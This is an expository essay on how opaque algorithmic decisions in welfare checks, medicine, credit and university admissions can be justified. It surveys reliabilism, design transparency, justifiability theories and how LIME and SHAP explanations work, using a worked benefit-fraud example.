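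A study of faces shows why Durán does not settle for accuracy. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 ID photos to distinguish people who had criminal convictions or were wanted by the police from everyone else. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure, which means it would correctly rank a pair of photos, one from each group, about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the first network had apparently found some real pattern in the photos. Durán still denies that the network's output could justify believing that someone is a criminal, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to any accepted body of knowledge about them.

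A system's reliability can also vary from place to place. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried Watson for Oncology, an IBM system for cancer care, only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgement of local doctors. A city that buys a benefit model from another city should therefore test it again on its own applicants.

The theory is less clear about what an investigator can justifiably believe about a flagged application. Of the flagged applications, 60% contain an irregularity, so the model is right most of the time, but an investigator who believed that every one of them did would be wrong 160 times. She has much better grounds for believing that a flagged application has about a 60% chance of containing an irregularity.

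Even that figure depends on how she groups the applications. Suppose 100 of the 400 flags concern self-employed people, and only 30 of these are right. The other 300 flags are then right 70% of the time. A self-employed applicant could fairly say the process that flagged her is right 30% of the time, while the agency says 60%. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. Every belief comes from many overlapping processes, some more reliable than others, and a reliabilist has to say which one determines whether the belief is justified. An agency should therefore publish error rates for groups that differ in relevant ways, not only an average.

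Another objection, from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, is that some errors are so egregious that they should lower people's confidence in an algorithm, however rarely they occur. Most people would trust a benefit model less if it sometimes gave its highest score to a blank form, even if this hardly changed its error rate. Durán defends his theory against this objection in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025).

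A system's reliability justifies believing its output, but an agency also has to act on that output. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) accept that reliability is necessary but not sufficient to justify acting.

### What happens when people use the output

In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue that accuracy does not guarantee benefit. A correct diagnosis helps a patient only if the doctor interprets it well and the patient accepts the treatment. A less accurate system that people can interpret may therefore do more for patients' health than a more accurate opaque one. Against London, they argue that a preference for accurate opaque systems may itself be what he calls a lethal prejudice.

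The same could happen in the benefit check. Suppose investigators find only 150 of the 240 irregularities in the flagged files because they can't tell what to look for. A simple rule list might flag 400 applications, of which only 200 have irregularities, but if the rules also showed investigators where to look, they might find 190 of those.

This is an objection to judging a model by its accuracy alone, but not to judging it by results, because Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard also appeal to results, measured at a later stage. London could largely agree, since the trials he wants would measure what happens to patients. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, similarly treats opacity as a problem insofar as it may keep a medical model from working in new settings or keep doctors from making good decisions with it.

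The latest version of computational reliabilism takes in the people who use the system. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, evaluate a person and an AI system together as one process. An outsider, such as a patient or a regulator, is justified in accepting their joint prediction if and only if that process is reliable for the task. One sign of this is complementarity, which means that the two make fewer errors together than either would alone:

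L(joint) < min{L(human), L(AI)}

Here *L* measures the errors that each makes on the same cases. Suppose a caseworker reads all 400 flagged files before the agency investigates anyone. Without her, the model makes 320 errors: 160 wrong flags and 160 missed irregularities. She drops 50 wrong flags and 10 right ones, which leaves 110 wrong flags and 170 missed irregularities, or 280 errors. If caseworkers alone would make 360 errors, the combination does better than either, with 40 fewer errors than the model alone.

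Ferrario and colleagues then subtract the cost, writing the net gain as Δ − λ*c*, where Δ is the reduction in errors, *c* is the cost and λ is the smallest reduction that the institution will accept for each unit of cost. At 15 minutes a file, the caseworker spends 100 hours to avoid 40 errors, so the review is worth it only if the agency is willing to spend two and a half hours to avoid one error. Ferrario and colleagues want institutions to publish this threshold and say how they chose it.

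Complementarity does not prove that a process is reliable, because a poor model and a poor caseworker can do better together than either does alone and still do badly. A reliable process doesn't require complementarity either, since nobody can improve on a perfect model. Complementarity is also hard to achieve. Ferrario and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies, which found that people working with AI did not on average beat the better of the two working alone, and did significantly worse in prediction tasks. An agency therefore can't assume that adding a caseworker makes an opaque model more reliable, and has to measure how well the two perform together.

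### What the system is for

All these measurements depend on what counts as an error. An agency can be very good at finding irregularities that it has no good reason to look for. In 2018 David Weinberger, a researcher at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, proposed that society decide what developers must optimise deep-learning systems for. As Quartz reported, he thought that simplifying such a system until people could understand it would defeat the point of using one. Regulators can decide whether a self-driving car should put speed or safety first without understanding its neural network. They would then look at patterns in the results, because no system will be free of errors. Weinberger wanted the debate to be about what society wants from a system and what it is "willing to give up to get it".

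The benefit check involves such a choice. An application with a 60% chance of a $100 error has an expected error of $60, while one with a 20% chance of a $900 error has an expected error of $180. The agency should investigate the first if it wants to find as many irregularities as possible, and the second if it wants to correct as much money as possible. Applicants and taxpayers can argue about which goal the agency should choose without knowing anything about decision trees.

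In *A Plea for Inexplicability*, Weinberger (2023) describes explanations as tools that people make for particular purposes, and supports efforts to improve them. He thinks some models will remain inexplicable because the patterns they capture in the world are too complex. His 2018 proposal relies on developers being able to make a system pursue the purpose society has chosen. They can fail if they choose a poor training target or if the model learns something other than its target.

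How people can hold an organisation to the purpose also depends on how precisely they can state it. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) compares explanation with two alternatives: statistical evidence about a system's overall performance, and theoretical guarantees, which are mathematical proofs that a system has some property.

| Approach | Where it works well | Main limit | Use in the benefit check |
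|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The objectives are unclear or the inputs may be wrong | It costs effort and may reduce accuracy | Finding out whether a mistyped income led to a flag |
| Statistical evidence | People can define good and bad outcomes precisely and can wait for some bad ones to happen | It cannot show who was at fault in a particular case | Showing that 160 of 400 flags were wrong |
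| Theoretical guarantee | People can define both the problem and the solution mathematically | Few real problems meet this condition | Proving that the agency scored every application with the same model |

Statistical evidence suits systems under strict liability, a legal rule that makes whoever causes an injury pay for it regardless of fault. If the agency had to compensate everyone it investigated needlessly, those people would not need to show what went wrong inside the model. Some kinds of discrimination also appear only in statistics, because no single decision looks suspicious.

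Doshi-Velez and colleagues still recommend that AI systems provide explanations wherever the law would require them from people. They think this is usually feasible, because someone can change one input and see whether the output changes. But if a system makes fewer errors overall without giving explanations, they suggest that society might accept it, as long as someone monitors whether the errors fall disproportionately on protected groups and whether they even out for each individual.

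Their survey of US law describes a similar division of labour for human officials. An agency that adopts a new policy must explain it publicly. A court reviewing a particular decision under that policy will usually presume it was correct and ask only whether it was arbitrary. But a judge who imposes a criminal sentence must explain it so that the defendant can detect and challenge a mistake. The law sometimes accepts a defence of the general policy, but requires more when a decision can take away someone's freedom.

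Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, because somebody decided it was fit for a purpose and must have had reasons. Others can examine those reasons by asking what requirements the designers set, which alternatives they rejected and how they tested the result. They can also compare the system's inputs with its outputs and with what happens to people afterwards. Suppose a lender's model learns that well-dressed borrowers tend to repay their loans. The correlation may be strong, but nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, so a proper review would reject the model. Kroll would call deploying an inadequate system malpractice, and he thinks an organisation should not be able to excuse it by calling the system inscrutable.

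Kroll also says that people can always examine and explain a system's mechanisms. This is hard to reconcile with today's large neural networks, which even their makers cannot fully explain. The rest of his argument needs only the weaker claim that an organisation can be expected to say what it wanted a system to do and why it thought the system would do it. This expectation puts the burden of proof on the city agency, though an applicant still would not learn from it why the model picked her.

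### Design publicity

In *Transparency as design publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) set out what an organisation should publish so that the public can judge whether its system is justified. Like Pamuk, they object that an explanation of one person's result does not show why the features it names should matter. It also does not show whether errors fall mainly on one group, because that pattern appears only across many decisions. Their proposal is meant for members of the public who want to judge the system impartially, and they do not claim that it meets every need an individual might have.

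On this view, justification begins with value transparency, which means publishing the goal, the reasons for it and any constraints on how the organisation may pursue it. The city agency might say that it wants to pay the right amount, that this protects claimants from underpayment and taxpayers from waste, and that it will try not to burden any group unfairly. The published goal should also be the real one. If managers bought the model to cut spending, a statement about accurate payments does not explain why they use it.

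Translation transparency means publishing how people turned the goal into something measurable. Loi and colleagues imagine a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. If the vendor trains the system only to get as many classifications right as possible, turning away an innocent fan counts as just as bad as letting in a terrorist. Security experts would probably object, but they can do so only if they know about the choice.

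In the benefit check, the agency would publish its definition of an irregularity, including any tolerance for small errors. It would also explain how far down the ranked list its investigators go. Let *p* be the probability that an application contains an irregularity, *M* the harm of missing one and *W* the harm of a needless investigation. An investigation is worthwhile on average if

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*W*, which is the same as *p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

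Suppose the last application the agency investigates from its list has a 30% chance of containing an irregularity. Investigating it makes sense only if missing an irregularity is more than 2.3 times as bad as investigating someone needlessly. A shortage of staff might explain why the agency doesn't investigate more applications, but it can't justify investigating as many as it does.

Performance transparency means publishing how well the system achieves the goal, how people tested it and on what data. Overall accuracy can be misleading. The agency's model classifies 1,680 of 2,000 applications correctly, or 84%, but a model that flagged nobody would get 80% right. The agency would give a clearer picture by reporting that 60% of flags are correct, that the model finds 60% of irregularities and that it flags 10% of the applications that are in order. It should also give these figures for different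 groups, and say whether the test cases came from its own city and how old they are.

Loi and colleagues also require what they call consistency transparency, which means the agency must show that it applies the same model to everyone. Computer scientists have proposed ways to prove this without revealing the model's rules. If the agency retrains the model every month, an application that would have passed in March might lead to an investigation in June. The agency would have to announce and justify such changes, for example by showing that performance had improved considerably.

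An agency could publish all of this and still have an unjustified system, because disclosure does not improve a bad goal or lower a high error rate. But it does give critics specific claims to dispute. Loi and colleagues expect people to revise these choices as public understanding changes.

### Whether a justified system can justify its mistakes

An applicant might accept the agency's goal, target and error rates and still object to being investigated when her own application is in order. Loi and colleagues reply with an argument based on Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls judges economic institutions by their general tendencies, such as how well the worst-off groups can expect to do under them, rather than by checking whether each person has received the right share. If the institutions are just and officials administer them impartially, the resulting shares are just, whatever they turn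 out to be.

In this argument, an algorithm is like an institution. Its goals and constraints take the place of the principles of justice, and its performance shows how well it satisfies them. Some errors are unavoidable because the information that would prevent them doesn't exist, is too expensive or would invade people's privacy. If the agency made an arbitrary exception for one person, it would fail to respect everyone else equally. Loi and colleagues give the example of a hospital that allocates a scarce life-saving treatment by lottery, until someone recognises the head physician's son and gives it to him. If the agency made an exception for everyone who wanted one, the system would stop achieving its goals. Loi and colleagues conclude that if a system is justified and the agency uses it consistently, all the resulting decisions are justified, including those based on incorrect predictions.

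On this view, the agency did not wrong the 160 people it investigated needlessly, even though the model was mistaken about them. This conclusion depends on several conditions that the benefit check may not meet.

Whether a fair procedure makes its results just depends on the kind of procedure. Rawls contrasts fair gambling with a criminal trial. Any result of a fair lottery is just, because only the draw can settle who ought to win. In a trial, the defendant either committed the crime or did not, and convicting an innocent person is an injustice even if the court followed every rule. The benefit check seems closer to a trial, since an application either contains an irregularity or does not. If so, a fair procedure may excuse the agency's mistakes, but it does not make them just.

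The agency can reply that an investigation is not a penalty. An application either contains an irregularity or it doesn't, but there may be no fact about who deserves an investigation. If so, the argument can justify a needless investigation, but not a false finding at the end of it. This reply is plausible when an investigation takes an hour of someone's time. It is much less plausible when the agency suspends payments for six weeks, because the applicant then suffers much the same loss as someone caught breaking the rules.

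The errors must also be hard to avoid. Loi and colleagues point out that some predictions concern free choices, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole, and nobody can predict these perfectly. The benefit check concerns something already true or false when the application arrives, and the agency could often get the information it lacks with a phone call. If calls would cheaply clear 50 of the 160 people, the agency can't defend investigating those 50 by saying that all predictions are imperfect.

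Consistency itself can make the burden less fair. If the agency chose 400 of the 2,000 applicants at random every year, any given person would have a 1 in 125 chance of being chosen three years in a row. That would happen to about 13 of the 1,600 people whose applications are in order. But a fixed model gives the same score to anyone whose details stay the same, so the agency might needlessly investigate the same 160 people every year. This would fail the condition, mentioned by Doshi-Velez and colleagues, that errors should even out for each individual. The agency could give a lower priority to anyone its investigators have recently cleared, and it would still be acting consistently as long as it did so for everyone.

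The same reasoning applies to mistakes in the data. An applicant who shows that the agency recorded her income wrongly is asking it to apply its rule to the correct facts. The agency can do this for everyone without defeating the purpose of the check, so her request is different from the favour that the head physician's son received.

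## The view that each decision needs its own justification

On Loi and colleagues' account, an agency with a justified system does not wrong the people its model flags by mistake. Other philosophers and legal scholars think the agency still owes each of those people reasons why the decision about them is right. These scholars do not ask how the model reached its output, which they consider either impossible to know or irrelevant.

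### Why a reconstruction is not enough

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, begin with two medical systems. One predicts when a patient will die, and the other ranks people waiting for a donated organ. Explaining how the first reached its prediction would not settle whether a doctor should tell the patient about it, and explaining how the second ranks people would not show that it allocates organs fairly. They also imagine a ranking formula that anyone can read. It uses sensible factors, except that it lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if she drives a red sports car, so people who understood the formula would trust it less.

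Their case against post-hoc explanations uses the distinction between motivating and normative reasons. Suppose a bank refuses Steve a loan and he asks why. He expects a motivating reason, meaning what led to the refusal. Popular methods such as LIME and SHAP instead approximate the model around his case, and the weights they report for him would not hold for Stacey, another applicant. Steve learns one way of arriving at the refusal, which may not be how the model arrived at it, so he doesn't get the motivating reason he expected. He doesn't get a good normative reason either, because the method is an automatic calculation that does not track what matters morally. In an earlier article, *Algorithmic Explainability* (2023), Babic and Cohen called such explanations "fool's gold".

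A justification avoids this problem because it is not presented as a report of a motive. Babic and colleagues compare it with the work of an appeal court. In US federal courts, an appeal judge usually accepts the trial court's findings of fact, then asks whether the trial judge made legal errors and whether the stated reasons are sound. The appeal judge does not try to find out what motivated the trial judge. Even if the trial judge is a former prosecutor who favours the police, the ruling stands if the stated reasons support it.

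The analogy is imperfect because a trial judge writes his own reasons and has to answer for them, whereas an opaque model produces only a score, so somebody else must write the reasons. Babic and colleagues accept that reviewing a justification differs from asking for one in the first place, and that a bribe would matter on appeal. A bribe matters because it suggests that the judge would have ruled the same way whatever the facts were, and people might have the same worry about a model that has learned to respond to ethnicity.

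### Tom's place in the queue

Tom needs a kidney, and an opaque system has put him low in the queue. According to Babic and colleagues, a justification would compare him with the other patients on how badly he needs the organ, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how many years of good health he could expect from it. It might also have to respect limits that hold whatever the consequences, such as a rule that race and religion must never count. People can discuss all of this without tracing the system's calculations.

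Now suppose there are 100 patients. Fifty are Black, in their twenties and in good health, and 50 are white, in their fifties and in poor health. The system gives the white patients the first 50 places, and Tom, who is Black, is 57th. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify this. A random draw would be a neutral procedure even if its result was not, but a fair one would put all the white patients first only about once in 10²⁹ attempts. Anyone who saw this queue would therefore have good reason to doubt the defence that the hospital drew the places at random.

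Babic and colleagues call a system justifiable if people can give a sufficiently acceptable ethical defence of how its use distributes expected benefits and harms. The defence can appeal to the procedure, the results or both. They say the choice depends on context. For example, a random draw may be acceptable for scarce vaccines in an emergency but is usually a bad way to allocate organs.

Tom would not quite get what he asked for under this definition. The evidence that something is wrong is the pattern across all 100 patients, which he couldn't see from reasons about his own case. Even if the pattern were fine, he could still have a complaint, for instance if a nurse had entered the wrong test result. Justifying a single decision therefore requires both facts about the person and a comparison with how others fared.

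Three questions remain open: how acceptable a justification must be, how to balance conflicting moral theories, and when an organisation owes a justification. Babic and colleagues would not expect one for every trade by a high-speed trading system, but think it particularly important when someone distributes scarce medical care. For decisions in between, people might get a justification only if they apply for it. Babic and colleagues suggest that requiring justifications commits decision-makers to claims that others can challenge, makes people stop and think, and shows respect to those who lose out. They admit that an organisation could use justifications merely to keep people quiet.

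European data protection law already contains part of this idea. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which deals with credit scoring, cites guidelines under which a lender should say what categories of data it uses, why they are pertinent and how it uses a profile to decide about the person concerned. Most of these items concern the system as a whole, and only the last concerns the individual borrower. The paper also reports that Berlin's data protection authority was the first to require a justification for automated decisions.

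### A second model that argues for the first

Savulescu and another philosopher, Anantharaman Muralidharan, take the idea further by imagining a "Justifiable AI" with two parts (Muralidharan and Savulescu, 2026). An opaque model makes a recommendation, and a second model, trained on the relevant subject and on moral philosophy, writes an argument that the recommendation is correct. A person then decides whether to accept it. The argument doesn't have to match the first model's calculations. *Three observations about justifying AI* (Muralidharan, Schaefer and Savulescu, 2022) had already sketched a two-part system of this kind for medicine.

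The main example for this view is Dave, who has late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years but would stop him enjoying food, and he sees little point in living if he can't share meals with his community. His doctor, Susan, overlooks this and favours chemotherapy. An AI model recommends palliative care, partly because of Dave's ethnicity, which happens to correlate with facts that make this the right choice. If Susan learned only that ethnicity had influenced the recommendation, she might reject good advice. An argument for palliative care that mentioned food would show her what she had missed.

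Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, want explanations closer to the model's own reasons. They argue that a person can be responsible for a decision based on a system's recommendation only if she has an explanation of that recommendation. Muralidharan and Savulescu reply that even a reliable model mostly uses stand-ins for the facts that matter, so knowing what led to a recommendation often won't help her judge whether the recommendation is right.

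Dave's case also shows a risk in their proposal. Susan's notes record his background but not his feelings about food, so any mention of food by a second model would be a guess about his values based on his ethnicity. That guess is useful if it prompts Susan to ask him, but harmful if she treats it as fact.

Muralidharan and Savulescu use a parole hearing to argue against simply trusting whichever system is right most often. Showing that a psychiatrist is extremely good at predicting reoffending would not satisfy a prisoner who has just lost her case, because she wants to know what makes her dangerous. They then compare system A, which is 99% reliable and gives no reasons, with system B, which is 80% reliable and gives reasons. When the two disagree, people should follow B if its argument contains a fact that shows A is mistaken in that case, even though following A seems the obvious choice.

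This is correct in principle, but B's argument would have to be very good. Suppose that each question has two possible answers and that the systems make mistakes independently. A alone is right in 19.8% of all cases (0.99 × 0.20), and B alone is right in 0.8% (0.01 × 0.80). When they disagree, A is therefore about 25 times as likely to be right. The user should side with B only if an equally convincing argument would appear more than 25 times as often when B is right as when it is wrong. An argument could meet that standard by citing a fact that the user can check, such as an allergy in the patient's file, but not merely by reading well.

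### Four uses of transparency

Muralidharan and Savulescu claim that justifiability serves fairness, planning, challenge and trust at least as well as transparency does. To test this for fairness, they imagine Sam, a Black man with a credit score of 680. A bank refuses him a loan, and the second model outputs a justification that refers to his income and to his score being below 720. The bank refuses similar white applicants only if they score below 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so a banker who sees one file at a time may not notice the unequal treatment. They propose that the bank regularly audit its stated reasons for consistency. They think it would need these audits even if it could read the model, because unequal treatment shows up only across many decisions, as Loi and colleagues also argue.

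Sam can't plan around a model that penalises him for his race, but he can try to meet a reasonable standard for credit. He can challenge a refusal for failing to meet the right standards, however the model calculated it. He also has more reason to trust a banker who can examine the argument for a refusal and take responsibility for it.

All of this depends on the banker acting on the stated reasons. If she follows whatever the model recommends, Sam could meet every stated standard and still be refused, and he would then want to know which factors affected the model's recommendation. Explanations also help people improve a decision process over time because, as *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* points out, people normally use them to make sure they change the right thing. An audit might reveal the bank's two thresholds without showing which part of the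 model produced them.

The two papers Savulescu co-wrote differ on who should write the justification. Babic and colleagues think people generally should not automate it. A model can learn what most people believe, but majorities can be wrong, as they were about slavery, and facts about opinion cannot settle which principle to adopt. Muralidharan and Savulescu have a model produce the moral argument and leave a person to accept or reject it. The disagreement is smaller when the model only compares a file with criteria people have already chosen, such as a published definition of an irregularity, and much larger when the model must decide whether a possible saving is worth intruding on someone's life.

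### Reasons that the recipient can accept

A sound argument may still mean nothing to the person who receives it. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, therefore treat justification as something that happens between people. They hold that an explanation succeeds if the recipient understands it, and a justification if she can accept its reasons even when the decision goes against her. They combine the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's account of how people reach agreement through discussion with the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman's view that an argument succeeds by winning its audience's reasoned agreement. From these they derive four kinds of justification, which they apply to university admissions in France.

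France long gave school-leavers a right to enter university. An admissions platform introduced in 2009 often used lotteries for popular subjects, and in December 2017 the country's highest administrative court stressed that this had no legal basis. In 2018 the government replaced the platform with Parcoursup, which uses the Gale-Shapley algorithm. The algorithm matches applicants with courses so that nobody is refused a course they prefer to their own while a lower-ranked applicant gets in. Universities set their own criteria, and some assess applicants by hand while others use local algorithms. A separate platform, Monmaster, handles master's degrees.

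| Kind of justification | What it appeals to | What happened in France |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | A scientifically sound method | The ministry offered technical help, but applicants wanted advice on which courses to choose |
| Norm-oriented | A law or a shared norm | The ministry said that the system was legal, but applicants thought that good students had earned a place |
| Expressive | Values that the recipient shares | Applicants received standard letters, and families complained that the process was dehumanised |
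| Communicative | Arguments that both sides can question | Applicants had hardly any chance to discuss the decision |

Rejected applicants file about 23,000 appeals a year with regional education authorities. They also write to universities, and a single department may receive 500 to 1,000 requests in a short period. Staff have little time to answer them, so many applicants get replies the university drafted in advance.

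Some of the replies also conceal the real reason. A book that Tajouri and colleagues cite reports that the rules forbid choosing master's students by their grades, but the director of one law programme said staff do so in practice. Monmaster then records a rejected applicant's level as "satisfactory" and an accepted one's as "excellent". One woman who wanted to become a notary had a good record and relevant internships, but felt nobody had considered them.

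Tajouri and colleagues conclude that the existing justifications mostly fail and that dialogue is the most promising remedy. Their case study supports the first conclusion well. The Gale-Shapley algorithm is well understood, but explaining it did not help because the applicants' questions were about human choices. The evidence for dialogue is weaker, because the study did not compare applicants who had a conversation with those who got a letter. Popular courses would also still have to reject good students. In a 2019 survey, 27% of students called Parcoursup unfair, and some of them might have said so even if a professor had explained the decision well.

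Acceptance is also a risky measure of success, since a person may accept a bad reason. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, try to reduce this risk by asking organisations to include arguments against their own position. Their example is a system that Austria's employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work. The sample justification gives points on both sides of the question of whether a wrong rating could harm someone. They distinguish such justifications from generated text that rationalises a model's output. They also want anyone who disagrees to be able to object easily.

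### Good reasons for bad decisions

The main objection to the whole approach is that people can find plausible reasons for almost anything. Tajouri and colleagues give the example of a company that automatically rejects job applicants who live outside a wealthy neighbourhood. The company says it hires nearby to support the local economy, but its real aim may be to exclude poorer or ethnic minority candidates.

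Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, measured how easily a decision-maker can find a justification to suit a decision. They used records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida and set aside 1,235 as test cases. A justification was a statement that people who shared one or two features with the defendant, such as the current charge and the number of earlier convictions, were significantly more or less likely to reoffend than defendants in general. Anyone could check the statement against the other records, but the decision-maker could search every combination of features and pick one that supported the decision.

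Zhou and Joachims then built a deliberately racist system, which ranked defendants by race. They found a justification for 88% of its decisions, compared with 92% for a system that predicted every case correctly. They could have justified either decision in more than two-thirds of the test cases (846 of 1,235).

This undermines one of Muralidharan and Savulescu's replies. They argue that any defence of an unjustifiable decision must contain a mistake of fact or reasoning, which an expert may catch. But the statements in this experiment passed the check a defendant could make. They were faulty because they left facts out, and a reader cannot notice a missing fact by rereading the text.

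The experiment also weakens their answer to Sam's case. When Zhou and Joachims compared justifications across many defendants, they found frequent contradictions. But honest justifications also contradicted each other, because they were simplifications, and no obvious threshold separated them from dishonest ones. An audit of the decisions would have worked better, since a system that ranks people by race produces very different results for different races.

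A defender of this view can fairly reply that these statements were poor justifications. If the facts support both decisions, a proper justification has to weigh those facts against each other and apply the same weights to the next defendant. But that requires much more than a paragraph of plausible text.

Muralidharan and Savulescu also acknowledge the danger that people will believe a bad argument, but they say a genuine reason still justifies a decision. This is true, but it doesn't help an official who has to tell genuine reasons from false ones. Muralidharan and Savulescu add that justifications should supplement reliability, not replace it, and that a more reliable model will need fewer bogus defences. They compare the second model to a peer reviewer, because people find mistakes in someone else's reasoning more easily than in their own.

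That last reply depends on a prediction about behaviour that most of the recent evidence goes against. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people accepted more of a language model's answers as correct when they saw its reasoning or an explanation written afterwards, and some of the answers they accepted were wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that persuasive explanations raised people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones and did not meaningfully improve accuracy. People who saw only the predictions showed some ability to tell good ones from bad.

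*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Participants said they used the explanations only slightly more often when the AI was right (55.5%) than when it was wrong (48.1%), but one reported spotting errors in the AI's logic. None of these experiments tested the kind of moral arguments Muralidharan and Savulescu have in mind, but they give little reason to expect that people would resist a bad one.

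Having the official write the reasons may help. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students received a mixture of sound and flawed AI suggestions for revising their writing. When they had to justify their choices in writing, they accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions instead of 65%, and about as many sound ones as before. This supports Babic and colleagues' claim that writing a justification makes people stop and think. The protection is incomplete, however. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) notes that people can give convincing reasons even for choices that an experimenter has secretly switched.

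Another option is to derive the decision from the reasons. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a system for matching patients with clinical trials in which logic software derives the decision from the entry criteria. The system records the derivation, the assumptions behind it and the conditions that would reverse the result. The stated reasons are then the ones that determined the decision, but this works only where people can write the criteria as precise conditions, which is easier for benefit eligibility than for deciding which applications look suspicious.

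### One wrongly flagged applicant

Suppose one of the 160 people the city agency flags by mistake declares a monthly wage of $1,000, while her employer last reported $1,400. A caseworker writes that the difference would change her benefit and that the agency checks every gap of this size. Her employer had cut her hours after sending the report. The agency had a good reason to investigate her, and she can answer it with one pay slip.

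*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) calls a decision epistemically correct if it follows from the evidence and the level of risk that the decision-maker has accepted, and normatively correct if it matches the truth. The agency's suspicion was epistemically correct and normatively wrong. The paper describes three kinds of evidence that should, by the decision-maker's own standards, make it reverse a decision. She might show that the agency recorded her wage wrongly, that it ignored a letter about her reduced hours, or that it has other, equally well-supported models that would not have flagged her. She can show any of these only if the agency kept the relevant records, because nobody can contest a rule or an input that was never recorded (*Record Sufficiency*, 2026).

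Now suppose that her file contains no discrepancy. A second model generates an explanation that she is self-employed, has moved recently and has an uneven income, and that such applications often contain irregularities. This may all be true, but if 300 applicants fit the description and the agency flagged only 60 of them, it does not explain why the agency is investigating her and not the others. The agency can truthfully say only that she had a high score and that it knows of nothing else against her.

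The agency could decide to investigate only when a caseworker can write down a specific reason. Suppose that caseworkers find one for 200 of the 240 correct flags and 90 of the 160 wrong ones. The agency would spare 70 people a needless investigation but miss 40 more irregularities. Judged by results alone, the rule is an improvement only if missing an irregularity is less than 1.75 times as bad as investigating someone needlessly. An agency that investigates applications with a 30% chance of an irregularity implies that missing one is more than 2.3 times as bad, so by its own standards it should reject the rule. Someone who thinks that the agency owes every applicant a reason specific to her case would adopt the rule anyway and accept the 40 missed irregularities.

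## How far technical explanations can be trusted

Vredenburgh relies on simple approximations of complex models, while Babic and Cohen call such approximations fool's gold. They disagree partly about a technical question, whether anyone can find out what drove an opaque system's output. The answer depends on the method and on the explanation's purpose.

### How LIME and SHAP explain a score

Both methods describe one output by giving each input a number. A tiny model shows how they work. Suppose it uses only two facts about an applicant to estimate the chance of an irregularity:

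| | No recent move | Recent move |
|---|---|---|
| Employed | 10% | 10% |
| Self-employed | 20% | 60% |

The agency investigates anyone who scores above 45%, so it investigates a self-employed applicant who has just moved. Anyone can read this table, but a real model with hundreds of inputs has far too many combinations to list.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to the opaque one in the neighbourhood of a single case. The software makes altered copies of the applicant's form, runs the opaque model on each copy, and finds a weighted sum that reproduces the scores. Suppose it uses her own form and the two copies that differ from it in one entry, which score 60%, 20% and 10%. This sum fits all three:

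score = −30 + 50 × (self-employed) + 40 × (recent move)

Each bracket is 1 if its description is true and 0 otherwise. Self-employment has the larger weight, so LIME would list it as the more important factor. But for an employed applicant who hasn't moved, the sum gives −30%, which is impossible, while the model gives 10%. The software never fitted the sum to anyone like him, so there was no reason to expect it to be accurate for him.

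The weights also depend on how much importance the software gives to combinations that differ from the applicant's form. If it gave all four combinations equal importance, the weights would fall from 50 and 40 to 30 and 20. With a real model, the software samples copies at random, so two runs with the same settings can differ. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this uncertainty.

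*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses Shapley values, a way of dividing a payout among players who earned it together. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) explains that each input is a player and the payout is the difference between the prediction being explained and the average one. If the four combinations of inputs are equally common, the average score is 25%, so for a score of 60%, SHAP has 35 points to divide.

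SHAP calculates how many points each fact adds by revealing the facts one at a time. Revealing self-employment first raises the score by 15 points, from 25% to 40%, the average among self-employed applicants. Revealing the move then adds 20 points. In the opposite order, the move adds 10 points and self-employment adds 25. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives 20 points to self-employment and 15 to the move. Twenty inputs can be revealed in more than two quintillion orders, so software usually has to estimate the averages or use the model's structure to calculate them.

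Lundberg and Lee show that, among additive methods of this kind, only one solution has a certain set of desirable properties. Its numbers are calculated correctly, but they would still mislead the applicant if she read them as the effect of changing her circumstances. SHAP gives her move 15 points, but without the move her score would have been 40 points lower. For an employed applicant who has just moved, SHAP gives the move 5 points, even though moving makes no difference to the score of anyone who is employed.

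The attribution also depends on the comparison group. If the software compared her only with self-employed people who had not moved, it would attribute 40 points to the move and none to self-employment.

### When explanations disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on four real datasets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84% had encountered such disagreements in their daily work, and they had no principled way of resolving them.

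Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore advises checking that two methods explain the same output and use the same comparison group before treating a disagreement as a sign that one is unreliable. It also cites a proof that no method of this kind can satisfy a short list of intuitive requirements at once, so better software will not remove the problem entirely.

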